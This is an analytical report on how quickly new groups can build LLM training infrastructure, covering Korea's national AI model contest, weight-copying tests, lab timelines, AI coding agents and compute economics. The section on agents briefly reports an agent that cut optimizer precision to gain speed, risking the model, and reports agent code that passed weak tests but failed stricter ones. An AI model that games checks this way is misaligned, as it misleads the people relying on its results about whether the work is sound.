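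SK Telecom left out methods that might have delayed it. The company postponed the Muon optimizer to a later model after tests showed that it slowed training in the company's software. A more efficient form of attention looked promising in small experiments but was unreliable in larger trial runs, so the engineers dropped it. To get a model that could answer with or without step-by-step reasoning, they fine-tuned one version for each mode and averaged the two sets of weights, with 80% from the reasoning version, rather than retrain repeatedly on different mixtures of data. They then fine-tuned the merged model again to correct the errors caused by the averaging.

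Upstage also planned its model around its chips and its deadline. It calculated that 480 B200s could train a model with about 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens in three months, and it kept the design close to gpt-oss-120b and Zhipu's GLM-4.5 to reduce risk. It compared several training frameworks and found DeepSpeed stable but slow. Megatron-LM had potential, but its code was hard to debug and its speed varied. Upstage picked TorchTitan, which was more than 50% faster than DeepSpeed.

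Even so, Upstage would probably have missed its target without further work. Its cluster first processed 4,000 tokens per second, apparently for each GPU, and eventually reached 7,200:

19.7×10^12 tokens ÷ (480 × 4,000 per second) ≈ 119 days

19.7×10^12 tokens ÷ (480 × 7,200 per second) ≈ 66 days

Changing how the software split the model produced one of the largest gains. Spreading a single copy over all 60 servers created too much traffic, so the engineers made six copies, each on ten servers. They also found that one step in choosing the experts switched to 32-bit numbers and never switched back, which slowed everything after it. Fixing that made training 13.7% faster. Loading the data had taken more than eight hours at every start because each process read the entire dataset. Once each process read only its own files, loading took about eight minutes.

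The B200 was also so new that some open software did not fully support it. Upstage had to patch Triton, a tool for writing GPU programs, and change its attention code before it could compile the model. PyTorch's developers have since fixed both problems, so a group starting today would not have to repeat that work.

LG also compromised to meet the deadline. Lee Jin-sik, who leads its EXAONE laboratory, told The Korea Times that LG had used only about half of its available training data for K-EXAONE.

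### The dispute over foreign weights

The ministry planned to eliminate one team in January but eliminated two. NC AI received low marks for performance and practical use. Naver Cloud was among the top four on points, but the ministry ruled that its model did not meet the requirement for independently trained weights.

KBS World reports that Naver directly used part of a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, while The Korea Herald reports that it fine-tuned existing foreign models. Either would break the rule, but the two imply different things about Naver's abilities. Xiaomi, for instance, borrowed Alibaba's image encoder for one of its models and still trained its own language model. Naver had also worked on Korean models with billions of parameters since at least 2021, when *What Changes Can Large-scale Language Models Bring?* described its HyperCLOVA model. Naver's elimination is therefore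 poor evidence that it could not have trained a model from random weights.

Naver said it was "not considering a reapplication or filing an objection", according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea’s homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms* (2026).

Weights can provide strong evidence of copying. A common test takes the same block of numbers from two models, a and b, and calculates their cosine similarity:

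similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

The result is 1 if the blocks are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Two blocks of n random numbers centred on zero typically have a similarity of about 1/√n. A matrix in one of Solar Open's experts contains about 5.2 million numbers (4,096 × 1,280), so the similarity expected by chance is about 0.0004. A value near 1 would be very hard to explain without copying.

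But the test can mislead if it compares the wrong weights. Normalization weights usually start at 1 and stay positive, so they look alike even in unrelated models. If they average 1 and typically vary by 0.2, two independent sets have a similarity of about 0.96. An investigator should therefore rely on the large matrices.

Comparing weights also can't detect a borrowed design. SK Telecom openly used DeepSeek's attention and expert-balancing methods, and its A.X K1 has the same number of layers (61) and width (7,168) as DeepSeek-V3. Upstage's design was close to existing ones too. The ministry let both teams through, so in practice its requirement to design the architecture did not rule out copying much of it from publications.

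The rules were similarly lenient about training data. Upstage used its own Solar Pro 2 and other developers' open models to generate 4.5 trillion tokens, and SK Telecom used open models to turn existing documents into reasoning exercises. Both companies started from random weights but trained partly on other models' output, as Arcee had with Trinity Large.

Upstage initialized about 2.3% of the parameters in its next model, Solar Open 2, by copying them from the first Solar Open, according to *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026). Reusing its own earlier weights doesn't make the model any less Korean, which shows that national independence and training from scratch are different requirements.

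### The second evaluation

The ministry wanted four teams, so it opened an extra round. Naver, NC AI and Kakao, which had missed the original shortlist, declined to enter. One start-up employee told Korea JoongAng Daily that organising a large consortium was itself a heavy burden for a small company. Motif Technologies, another start-up, eventually took the open place.

The second evaluation ended on 18 August 2026. By then, the three remaining original teams had released much larger models. LG AI Research more than tripled the size of its model, to 750 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active (*K EXAONE 2.0 750B A37B*). SK Telecom trained A.X K2 from scratch on fewer tokens than its predecessor but with a better data mixture, according to *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). The index scores below come from SBS's *독파모 글로벌 평가 '이변'…모티프·업스테이지 1·2위*.

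| Team | Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens | Artificial Analysis index | Went through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motif | Motif 3 | – | – | – | 47 | No |
| Upstage | Solar Open 2 | 250 billion | 15 billion | 10 trillion | 37 | Yes |
| SK Telecom | A.X K2 | 688 billion | 33 billion | under 10 trillion | 35 | Yes |
| LG AI Research | K-EXAONE 2.0 | 750 billion | 37 billion | – | 31 | Yes |

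Motif had the highest index score but lost, largely because of how the contest awarded points. The index counted for 25 of the contest's 100 points, and Motif's score of 47 earned it 11.9 (서 (2026), in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*). The organisers apparently divided the index score by four, so Motif's ten-point lead over Upstage on the index became a lead of only about 2.5 contest points.

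The other categories could easily cancel that out. The gap between first and last place was 5.0 points among users (49 heads of AI start-ups and 185 members of the public) and 2.4 among the experts. Vice minister Ryu Je-myung acknowledged Motif's benchmark results but said it had scored lower than the others on usability (정 (2026), in *[뉴스줌인] 독파모 2차전, 벤치마크 1위도 탈락…'사용성'이 승부 갈랐다*).

The government says that Korea is catching up, but the gap has narrowed only because of a model from Motif, the team that the ministry eliminated. In January, Korea's best model, from LG, scored 32 on the index, 19 points behind GPT-5.2's 51. By August, Motif's model scored 47, 16 points behind Claude Opus 5's 63 (이, *독자 AI모델 업스테이지·SKT·LG 3곳 다음 단계 진출…모티프는 고배*). The best remaining team was 26 points behind, a wider gap than LG's in January.

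Even this comparison is rough. SBS notes that scores can move by 10 to 20 points when Artificial Analysis replaces major tests, and that the index does not cover Korean. These limitations also make it hard to interpret LG's score, which fell from 32 to 31 even though its model was three times as large. Lim Woo-hyung, co-head of LG AI Research, said the improvement might look modest but LG needed the larger model to compete with the leading ones (안 and 서 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것*).

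The ministry had planned to choose the final two teams by the end of 2026 but now expects to do so in early 2027. It is also discussing a new form of support for developing a frontier model.

### Experience and the rankings

The rankings do not clearly follow experience. LG had years of research experience and came first in January, but its second model had the lowest index score of the four. Motif joined after the first evaluation, so it had at most seven months in the contest, but its model scored highest. Motif was not a beginner, however. It wrote its own optimizer and GPU programs and designed its own architecture and tokenizer, according to OhmyNews' *독자 AI 모델 '3강' 굳혔다... 업스테이지·SKT·LG AI연구원 다음 단계로*.

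The contest can't show how much longer a complete novice would have needed, because the government had selected the teams and the leading ones had all trained models before. The teams also had unequal resources. In the first round, SK Telecom's 1,536 H200s had about 1.4 times the combined peak speed of Upstage's 480 B200s. They spent their time differently, too. Upstage worked on connecting its model to the web portal Daum and running it on Korean chips, SK Telecom put its model into large commercial services, and LG aimed at industrial uses. The judges rewarded such work, although it wouldn't count in a ranking of training stacks.

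SK Telecom's progress is more informative than its rank. Its largest A.X 3.1 model had 35 billion parameters, and in about four months the team trained a model with 519 billion. Despite the team's experience, its first configuration ran at a quarter of the planned speed, but the team found the problem in time to finish the run.

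## How long it took, and what shortened it

The table below lists the groups from the earlier sections that have at least a rough starting date, along with Mistral AI, a French start-up founded in 2023. Mistral AI reported in *Bringing open AI models to the frontier* (2023) that its first model took three months of work.

Each duration is measured up to the model named, which is not always the group's first. The MFU figures for DeepSeek, Arcee and SK Telecom were estimated from the length of the training run, so time lost to failures lowers them.

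| Group and model | Start of the clock | Experience at the start | Chips | Time | Standing at release | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, Gopher | Work on larger models, late 2019 | Leading laboratory | – | About 14 months | Better than GPT-3 | – |
| EleutherAI, GPT-NeoX-20B | Group forms, July 2020 | Mostly engineers and hobbyists | Lent by CoreWeave | 18 months | Weaker than GPT-3 | 38% |
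| Meta, OPT-175B | Project begins, October 2021 | Dense models up to 13 billion parameters | 992 A100s | 11 weeks to the trained model | Roughly level with GPT-3, behind the best | About 35% |
| Tsinghua, GLM-130B | Offer of chips, April 2022 | Prepared university team | 768 A100s | Just over 3 months | Probably better than GPT-3 | – |
| xAI, Grok-1 | Incorporation, March 2023 | Google, DeepMind, OpenAI | – | 8 months | Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 11% (in 2026) |
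| Reka, Reka Flash | Last co-founder leaves Google, April 2023 | Google, DeepMind | About 500 A100s, later up to 5,000 GPUs | 10 months | Level with GPT-3.5 | – |
| Mistral, Mistral 7B | Launch, May 2023 | DeepMind, Meta | About 500 GPUs | About 4 months | Best open model of its size, by its own tests | – |
| Imbue, 70B model | Founding, 2021 | Two earlier start-ups | 4,088 H100s | 2 to 3 years | Near Llama 3 70B, by its own tests | – |
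| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V3 | High-Flyer's cluster project, about 2020 | Earlier, smaller cluster | 2,048 H800s | Over 4 years | Comparable to GPT-4o, by its own account | 34% |
| Microsoft, MAI-Thinking-1 | Unit forms, March 2024 | DeepSpeed, staff from Inflection | 8,192 GB200s | 27 months | Behind the strongest models | 20% |
| Reflection AI, Beam | Founding, March 2024 | DeepMind | 6,144 GPUs | Probably over 2 years | – | 18% |
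| Meta, Muse Spark | Rebuild begins, July 2025 | Several generations of Llama | – | 9 months | Near the frontier, except in coding and long tasks | – |
| Arcee, Trinity Large | Decision to build, July 2025 | One model with 4.5 billion parameters | 2,048 B300s | 6 months | Base model level with an open one from six months earlier | About 10% |
| SK Telecom, A.X K1 | Contest project, 2025 | Models up to 35 billion parameters | 1,024, then 1,536 H200s | About 4 months | Near DeepSeek-V3.1 in some areas | About 20% |

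The times range from 11 weeks to more than four years, but an average would mean little because they are measured from such different starting points. Meta already had clusters, software and trained staff, and its 11 weeks are counted from the decision to do one particular run. DeepSeek's four years include the time since a hedge fund planned a cluster for other purposes.

The comparison is fairer if every group is timed from when its company or team formed. By that measure, Mistral took about 4 months, xAI 8, Reka more than a year, and EleutherAI 18 months. Microsoft took 17 months to show its first large model. Teams that had already trained a model and then decided to build a bigger one were generally quicker. SK Telecom took 4 months and Arcee took 6.

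### Mistral's four months

Mistral's founders had worked on language models at large companies. Arthur Mensch came from DeepMind, and Guillaume Lample had led the development of Meta's Llama. Mensch told the investor Elad Gil, in *Discussion w Arthur Mensch, CEO of Mistral AI*, that the first model appeared about four months after the founding. SiliconANGLE (2023) dates the company's launch to May 2023 and its first funding, €105 million, to four weeks later. The "three months" in Mistral's announcement therefore seems to count from the funding, and it includes hiring the team. Mistral had planned to release its first models in 2024.

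Mistral AI started with no GPUs and trained Mistral 7B on about 500. The company says it built its software and data pipeline from scratch, but it had outside help. *Mistral 7B* (2023) thanks CoreWeave for round-the-clock support with the cluster. It also thanks the operators of the Leonardo supercomputer and the maintainers of FlashAttention, vLLM and other open software. CoreWeave attributes part of Mistral's speed to quick access to H100s, but it rented them to Mistral and so has an interest in saying this.

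Mistral chose to build a small model because Mensch had noticed that many developers were building on the smallest version of Llama, with 7 billion parameters, although it wasn't good enough for what they wanted. In the company's own tests, Mistral 7B, with 7.3 billion parameters, beat Llama 2 13B on everything except knowledge questions, where the two were about equal.

A simple calculation shows how much easier this made the task. If all 500 GPUs were H100s and ran at an MFU of 40%, a month of training would provide:

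500 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 2.6×10^6 seconds ≈ 5.2×10^23 FLOP

That is enough to train a model the size of Mistral 7B on about 12 trillion tokens, but a 70-billion-parameter model on only 1.2 trillion, well below the 2 trillion that Imbue used.

### What shortened the work

No two groups differ in only one respect, so each of the comparisons below is suggestive at best.

Reka and Imbue offer the best comparison for judging how much experienced people help. Both trained on new, unreliable H100 clusters at around the same time, but Reka relied on its founders' judgement while Imbue ran thousands of small experiments. Both ended up with a respectable model, which suggests that experience can replace much of the computation used for experiments. But Imbue's model was more than three times as large, and Imbue had far more chips in one place. Neither company has published how long the engineering alone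 took, so the number of months that experience saved is unknown.

GLM-130B and GPT-NeoX-20B are the most comparable projects for judging how having chips affected the time taken, since sponsors supplied the computing for both. EleutherAI, which built GPT-NeoX-20B, had to change sponsors because its first chips were too slow for the model it wanted, while the Tsinghua team behind GLM-130B had enough chips from the start. However, the Tsinghua team was also better prepared, and its three months exclude its work before the sponsor's offer.

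Adapting open software can save time. Arcee took six months using a modified TorchTitan, while Microsoft wrote its own framework and took at least 19, though its MFU was about twice as high. Software was not the only difference, since Microsoft also processed all its own data, while Arcee bought a finished dataset, and Microsoft's final run used almost five times as much computation.

The size of these programs also gives an idea of how much work they save. *PithTrain* (2026), which describes a new training framework for mixture-of-experts models, counts 149,000 lines of code in Megatron-LM, 167,000 in DeepSpeed and 38,000 in TorchTitan. A new group would need only part of that code, because these frameworks support many models and kinds of hardware that the group would never use.

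Money seems to buy larger runs more readily than faster ones. Reflection AI had far more money than Arcee, but its Beam model probably took longer than Arcee's Trinity Large, even counting only from Reflection's $2 billion funding round in October 2025. Beam used about two and a half times as much training computation, and Reflection also built a large reinforcement learning system. Arcee also left much of the work to its partners.

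Money matters more when it determines whether a group can get chips at all or survive a failed training run, which Arcee could hardly have done.

Comparing Mistral with xAI helps show how a modest target affects speed. Both companies started in spring 2023 with researchers from leading laboratories, and they presented their models five weeks apart. Mistral took about half as long as xAI. xAI's Grok-1 had 43 times as many total parameters as Mistral's model and scored 73% on the knowledge test MMLU, while Mistral said only that its model exceeded 60%. The companies also differed in funding and in what they planned to sell. Still, the smaller target probably explains much of Mistral's speed, and a group that copied its schedule could not expect to produce a frontier model.

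### What experience cannot save

Experienced people save time mainly by avoiding bad designs and by recognising a failing run early. SK Telecom's engineers, for instance, replaced a slow configuration in time to meet their deadline. More experience might not have prevented Arcee's collapsing experts, because the company was using a published method from DeepSeek that a more experienced team could also have chosen.

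Even great skill in training models would not have prevented the bad cables and broken GPUs that Reka and Imbue had to deal with.

A good team can reduce the time lost to each failure. Microsoft's run lost a much smaller share of its time to failures than the OPT-175B run did, although it used eight times as many GPUs. Part of this improvement came from years of published work on recovering from failures, which new groups can also use.

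Late deliveries are even harder to overcome. Reka waited about eight and a half of its ten months for most of its computing power, and better engineers could not have trained the same models much earlier without it.

### The groups that gave up or fell behind

Nearly every group in the table finished the model it set out to build. This makes the work look quicker than it is, because groups that fail rarely publish a timeline. Suppose ten groups start and six finish, after 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 and 17 months. The median for those six is 9 months. Counting the four that never finish as slower than the rest raises the median for all ten to 14.5 months. The real share of failures is unknown, so the table can't be corrected this way, but the typical time for a new group must be longer than the typical time in the table.

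Some of the companies that stopped were able to train models well. Inflection raised $1.3 billion in 2023 and in March 2024 claimed to be close to GPT-4 with 40% of the training computation. That same month, its founder Mustafa Suleyman and much of the staff left for Microsoft, and Inflection turned to selling AI services to businesses. Adept, which wanted to build AI agents for office work, had raised more than $400 million and released its own models before Amazon hired its founders in June 2024. Adept said that if it had kept developing its own large models, it would have had to spend a lot of its attention on fundraising.

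Neither company blamed its training stack. The harder problem was paying for a series of larger and larger models, which a table that lists only first models can't show.

Reflection AI took a long time for another reason: it didn't originally plan to pre-train. Its founders, Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, had worked on reinforcement learning at DeepMind and on Google's Gemini models. According to Kosner's article for the venture capital firm Sequoia, *The Race to Unlock Superintelligence*, the company at first ran reinforcement learning on other developers' open models. It changed course after Chinese companies took the lead in open models and its customers, mostly governments and regulated businesses, needed an alternative. It raised the $2 billion in October 2025 to train a model from scratch.

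Kosner's article mentions events of June 2026 but no finished Reflection model, so Beam probably came out that summer or later. That would be at least 27 months after Reflection was founded and at least about eight months after its funding round. The time since the funding round is closer to how long Reflection spent on pre-training, though it had already built some of its training software by the time of the round.

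Two other well-funded start-ups were slower to release models. Thinking Machines Lab, founded in early 2025 by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised about $2 billion that July. Its first product, released in October, was a service for fine-tuning other developers' open models. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in June 2024, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025. By the end of 2025 neither company had released a language model of its own. For Safe Superintelligence in particular, this is little evidence about its infrastructure, because the company said at its launch that it would release nothing before it had built a safe superintelligence.

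### Can AI agents do the engineering?

Coding agents could help a new group with the parts of the work that are mostly programming. The reports of their use at Xiaomi and xAI included no measurements, but other developers and researchers have tested what agents can do.

Anthropic tests each new model on a task close to this work. The model is given code that trains a small AI model and asked to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and that Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

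These numbers show rapid progress on a well-defined task, but they don't mean that agents can make real training runs 52 times as fast. Anthropic warns against that reading because the speedup depends heavily on how slow the original code is. MFU limits how much faster code can get. If the amount of arithmetic and the number format stay the same, code that can become 52 times as fast must have started below 2% of the machine's peak speed. Microsoft's stack, with an MFU of 20%, could become at most five times as fast.

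Anthropic also describes a case similar to an infrastructure team's daily work. A routine upgrade made tens of thousands of training jobs crash, and an engineer asked Claude to investigate. Claude tested one setting after another, found that a debugging option was the cause, and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that this would normally take two to three days. This is a single example, and Anthropic, which sells Claude, chose it.

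Outside researchers have tested agents on the kind of software that new groups use. In *InfraDev*, Deng, Ruan and colleagues (2026) asked agents to reimplement 36 real changes to three open-source programs. Nineteen were to Megatron-LM, and the others were to software for inference and reinforcement learning. The average change covered 17 files and about 1,800 lines. Each agent had two and a half hours and a machine with eight GPUs.

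The best of the six models, GPT-6 Sol, completed 14 of the 36 tasks (38.9%). On Megatron-LM, it completed 10 of 19. Each task took an average of 44 minutes and cost about $5, so a group could use the model to try many changes cheaply if engineers checked the results.

That checking is difficult. Of the agents' 216 attempts, 102 passed the projects' own tests, but a third of those failed additional tests that Deng and colleagues wrote. Some of the faulty code gave the right answer once and then left the program in a wrong state. Errors like this are especially dangerous in training because they can ruin a run without stopping it. The agents also rarely checked whether a change saved memory, time or network traffic, even when that was its purpose. Less than 2% of the checks in the agents' own tests measured any of these.

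The agents also depended on clear instructions. When two of the models got only the developers' original descriptions of the Megatron-LM changes, neither completed any tasks under the stricter tests. This was partly because the descriptions lacked details, such as function names the tests required. But an inexperienced group may not know what to specify either.

Agents do better with a working program to copy. In *ForgeTrain*, He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had agents write a separate training framework for each of seven combinations of model and chip, starting from an empty folder. The agents first had to reproduce the results of an existing framework bit for bit. They could then change the calculations to make them faster, as long as training quality stayed the same. The agents could not edit the tests, and a second agent looked for cheating.

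All seven frameworks were 5% to 33% faster than the ones they replaced. On an 8-billion-parameter model, MFU rose from 48.7% with Megatron-LM to 51.2% with its replacement. One framework overtook Megatron-LM after the agents had worked on it for about ten hours, and reached its final speed two or three days later. In a long comparison on another model, the final training losses were almost identical, at 1.3227 and 1.3226.

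The strict tests were necessary because, in a trial without them, an agent sped up training by storing the optimizer's numbers in 16 bits instead of 32, which could have damaged the model. The method also needs a trusted framework as a reference, so it builds on open software rather than replacing it. The speed comparisons used only two to eight chips, and the longer training runs used up to 32. He and colleagues have not tested the method on larger models, and nobody knows how well it would handle the failures and network problems of a cluster with thousands of chips.

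An earlier project shows how much the reference matters. In *VibeTensor*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA described how agents wrote a whole deep learning system, similar to PyTorch, in about two months. People set the goals but did not review the individual changes. The system could train small models, but He and colleagues put it at 1.7 to 6.2 times slower than PyTorch. In one bug, the code reused GPU memory without clearing it, which made training fail, but only after many steps. Xu and colleagues found that parts which worked well separately could be slow when combined. The system had only experimental support for multiple GPUs.

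AI agents have had mixed results writing distributed code, even for small clusters. *HPCAgent-Bench* (2026) had agents write programs that run a model across up to 16 GPUs. With some hints, Qwen3.8-27B beat PyTorch's distributed version in 8 of 11 cases. Two other models reached only 20% to 50% of PyTorch's speed.

New groups might get more out of agents by choosing software that is easy for agents to work with. The training framework PithTrain has about 11,000 lines of code and avoids the indirect structure of larger frameworks. An agent needed up to 62% fewer steps to add new features to PithTrain than to Megatron-LM. PithTrain was also faster in most of the published speed tests, though these used at most 32 GPUs. PithTrain's own developers made the comparison, and they left out tasks where a larger framework might have the advantage, such as making the same change to many models.

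Agents seem less useful for deciding what to build. In the two research projects described in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), they debugged code, managed GPUs and ran large experiments without help. They struggled when their first ideas failed and they had to find a better approach, which takes the kind of judgement that Reka got from its founders.

Even very good agents would shorten only part of a project. SK Telecom's project took 122 days, and pre-training took up 73 of them. If agents had halved the other 49 days, the project would still have lasted more than three months. They could have saved more time by speeding up the training, since the first configuration ran at only a quarter of the planned speed. But finding the faster configuration required tests on the cluster, which a group can't run before its chips arrive.

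## Whether infrastructure keeps competitors out

Observers disagree about what keeps newcomers from catching up with the leading AI companies. Some blame the cost of chips, others blame a shortage of know-how, and others think no barrier lasts long. Part of the disagreement comes from confusing the goal of reproducing what existing models already do with the goal of matching the best model in the world on the day the newcomer finishes.

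### Compute and money

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, make the best statistical case that compute is the barrier. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and attributed differences in their scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, to four factors: training compute, progress shared across the field, the developer's own methods, and factors specific to each model. Among the strongest models, compute accounted for 80% to 90% of performance. The compute used to train the best model grew about 5,000-fold over the period, while shared progress was worth only a 7.5-fold increase. They conclude that developers without superior access to compute will probably fall behind at the frontier.

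After studying the replications of GPT-3, Cottier similarly concluded that access to compute was the largest bottleneck to the spread of such models. Differences in spending have grown since then. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

Those who hold this view can also argue that well-funded companies can hire people who already have the know-how. Microsoft took over much of Inflection's staff, and Xiaomi hired one of DeepSeek's main developers. Inflection and Adept could both train models but struggled to pay for a series of larger ones.

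However, the statistics are weaker evidence about infrastructure than they seem, because Mertens and colleagues calculate compute from the size of the model and its training data. If two companies train models of the same size on the same amount of data, their runs count as the same amount of compute, even if one company wastes half its chips' time and needs twice as many chips to finish as quickly. Skill at using chips efficiently is therefore counted as part of compute, the factor that explains most of the differences.

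The study also relies on rough outside estimates for many closed models, and it leaves out reasoning models, which improve partly through reinforcement learning. A better model does not always need a larger training run. OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because the company put more effort into the later stages of training a smaller model, according to a newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

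Money did not guarantee quick results either, as Microsoft's slow start and Meta's disappointing Llama 4 showed. Capital looks necessary for staying at the frontier, but these companies needed a year or more to turn it into a competitive model.

### Know-how that stays inside companies

The same study supports the opposite view for smaller models. Mertens and colleagues found that some developers needed up to 61 times less compute than small developers to reach a given score. They conclude that a meaningful part of the gains is proprietary, so technology may spread more slowly than people often assume. Yi Tay's account of Reka also supports this view, since his team skipped most experiments by relying on judgement that no published paper fully conveys.

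But the 61-fold advantage is a poor measure of tacit knowledge. It belongs to Microsoft, whose small Phi models learned largely from synthetic text. Mertens and colleagues count good datasets and "teacher" models (stronger models whose outputs a developer trains on) as part of a company's secret sauce, so the number partly reflects Microsoft's training data. DeepSeek's advantage over small developers was only 2.3-fold. Two models from the same company could also differ by a factor of 41, even after allowing for compute and release date, which suggests that some companies can't reliably repeat their own best results and so have no complete recipe to keep secret.

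The cases suggest that infrastructure gives established labs a smaller but real advantage. Arcee's small team could borrow or buy most of its stack, and published methods spread within months. But the ability to diagnose problems in a particular cluster or a failing run remained hard to borrow, and SK Telecom would have missed its deadline without it.

### The "no moat" memo and what followed

In May 2023 the research firm SemiAnalysis published a leaked memo by Luke Sernau, a Google engineer, titled "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI". Two months earlier, the weights of Meta's LLaMA models had leaked, and hobbyists had quickly learned to adapt them very cheaply. Sernau argued that these open developers were solving problems the large companies still struggled with, and that customers would not pay for a closed model if a free one was about as good.

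The memo was right that open models would improve fast, but it said little about who would train them. The hobbyists were fine-tuning weights that Meta had produced on its own cluster. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that, on a test of unusual machine learning tasks called WeirdML, open models took more than a year to reach the level of GPT-4. The model that reached it, Llama 3 405B, also came from Meta, a large company. DeepSeek released a capable open reasoning model only four months after OpenAI showed its first one in September 2024, but DeepSeek had the use of High-Flyer's clusters.

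Shayne Longpre, a doctoral researcher at MIT, defends a more careful version of the view. He told Fast Company Middle East that "the moat is shrinking" and put the gap between the best closed and open models at three to six months. He said much of the recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, fine-tuning and letting models run longer before they answer. A group can do all of these with a base model that someone else has trained, as Prime Intellect did with INTELLECT-3.

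Published model weights weaken the barrier for anyone who wants a good model, but not for a group that has to train its own. A government that distrusts foreign weights, or a company whose supplier stops publishing them, still needs all the infrastructure for training.

### When a $500 million capability costs $20 million

Each year, better training methods and data reduce the compute needed to reproduce a fixed capability. The rate of this decline is important for anyone trying to reproduce that capability, and researchers have estimated it in several ways.

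*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14 months), which means it fell to about a third each year. The estimate is based on more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and covers only pre-training.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a study from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, put the results of 38 benchmarks on a single scale. They then described a model's capability C in terms of its training compute F:

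C = k × ln(F) + b

Here k measures how much capability rises with compute, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. They estimated k at 0.168 from three generations of Llama models, because the models within a generation share a recipe. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for the same capability fell by:

e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6 times a year

The result depends heavily on k. The Llama 2 models alone would give 4 times a year and the Llama 3.1 models 20 times.

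MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives much higher figures. MIRI is a research institute that wants governments to halt the development of more powerful AI. Its researcher chose a series of scores on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index and tracked the least compute any model had needed to reach each one. That compute fell by a median factor of 16 a year across the scores, and by a factor of about 60 in a weighted average. Results for individual scores ranged from 2 to 30,000, which shows how much a few unusual models can matter. The researcher's best guess is a factor of 20 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

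Suppose a capability takes $500 million of compute today, and a smaller group can spend $20 million. The cost has to fall by a factor of 25:

years = ln(500 ÷ 20) ÷ ln(annual fall)

The last two columns of the table change one assumption each.

| Annual fall in compute | Years until $20 million is enough | If a dollar also buys 1.5 times as much compute each year | If only $5 million can go into the final run |
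|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.9 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 6 times | 1.8 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| 16 times | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| 60 times | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.1 |

The basic calculation assumes that both sums cover only the final training run, that chip prices stay the same, and that the small group uses its chips as well as the leader did. It also assumes that the group has access to the new methods and starts with a working stack. The figure for improvement in chips is based on *From AGI to ASI* (2026), which puts long-term growth in compute per dollar at about 1.5 times a year. The last column allows for experiments and failed attempts. A March 2026 newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* found that final runs account for a minority of companies' spending on research compute.

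By the same formula, a group whose stack reaches an MFU of only 11%, the figure reported for xAI, needs 3.6 times as many chip-hours as one at 40%. If its budget is fixed, it has to wait until the required compute has fallen by another factor of 3.6. That takes about 14 months if required compute falls by a factor of 3 each year, 9 months if it falls by a factor of 6, and 4 months if it falls by a factor of 60. Bad infrastructure can therefore delay the reproduction of a known capability by a year or so, but not prevent it.

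### Doubts about the rate

Higher rates of algorithmic progress are plausible for a group that is catching up, because it can learn from existing models. The 2025 study by Ho and colleagues left out distilled models, while MIRI's researcher deliberately included them. As a check, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* compares two models from Alibaba's Qwen series. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with about one-eleventh of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall almost 50-fold per year.

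That comparison leaves out the cost of running the newer model, which reasons at length before it answers and produced about seven times as many tokens on the index's tests. Part of the saving in training is therefore lost each time the model is used. Critics of the post added that newer models are more likely to have been trained for the tests or on the questions themselves. One critic still expected the compute needed for a given score to fall almost 13-fold over the following year, so that critic and the post agree that a threefold fall per year is too low an estimate for groups that are catching up.

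*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimates a slower pace of algorithmic improvement, 3.2 times a year, from the cost of running open models at a fixed level of performance. This measures the cost of using models rather than training them, but MIRI's researcher also takes falling prices as a reason for some caution.

Small developers may not get the full benefit of more efficient training methods. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to explain an earlier estimate that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements from small models one at a time and could account for less than a factor of 10. Most of the rest came from the move to the transformer and DeepMind's Chinchilla recipe for balancing a model's size with its data, both of which help more in larger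 training runs. They conclude that algorithmic progress has helped rich developers more than poor ones.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats this finding as conclusive, which goes too far. The experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, and the conclusions about large runs are extrapolations. The objection also applies more to a university group than to one with $20 million. At $2 per H100-hour and an MFU of 40%, $20 million buys:

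10^7 hours × 3,600 seconds × 4×10^14 FLOP per second ≈ 1.4×10^25 FLOP

That is about two-thirds of Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute and over a hundred times the largest scale Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to. The group would still be at a disadvantage if the next important method worked only above 10^26 FLOP.

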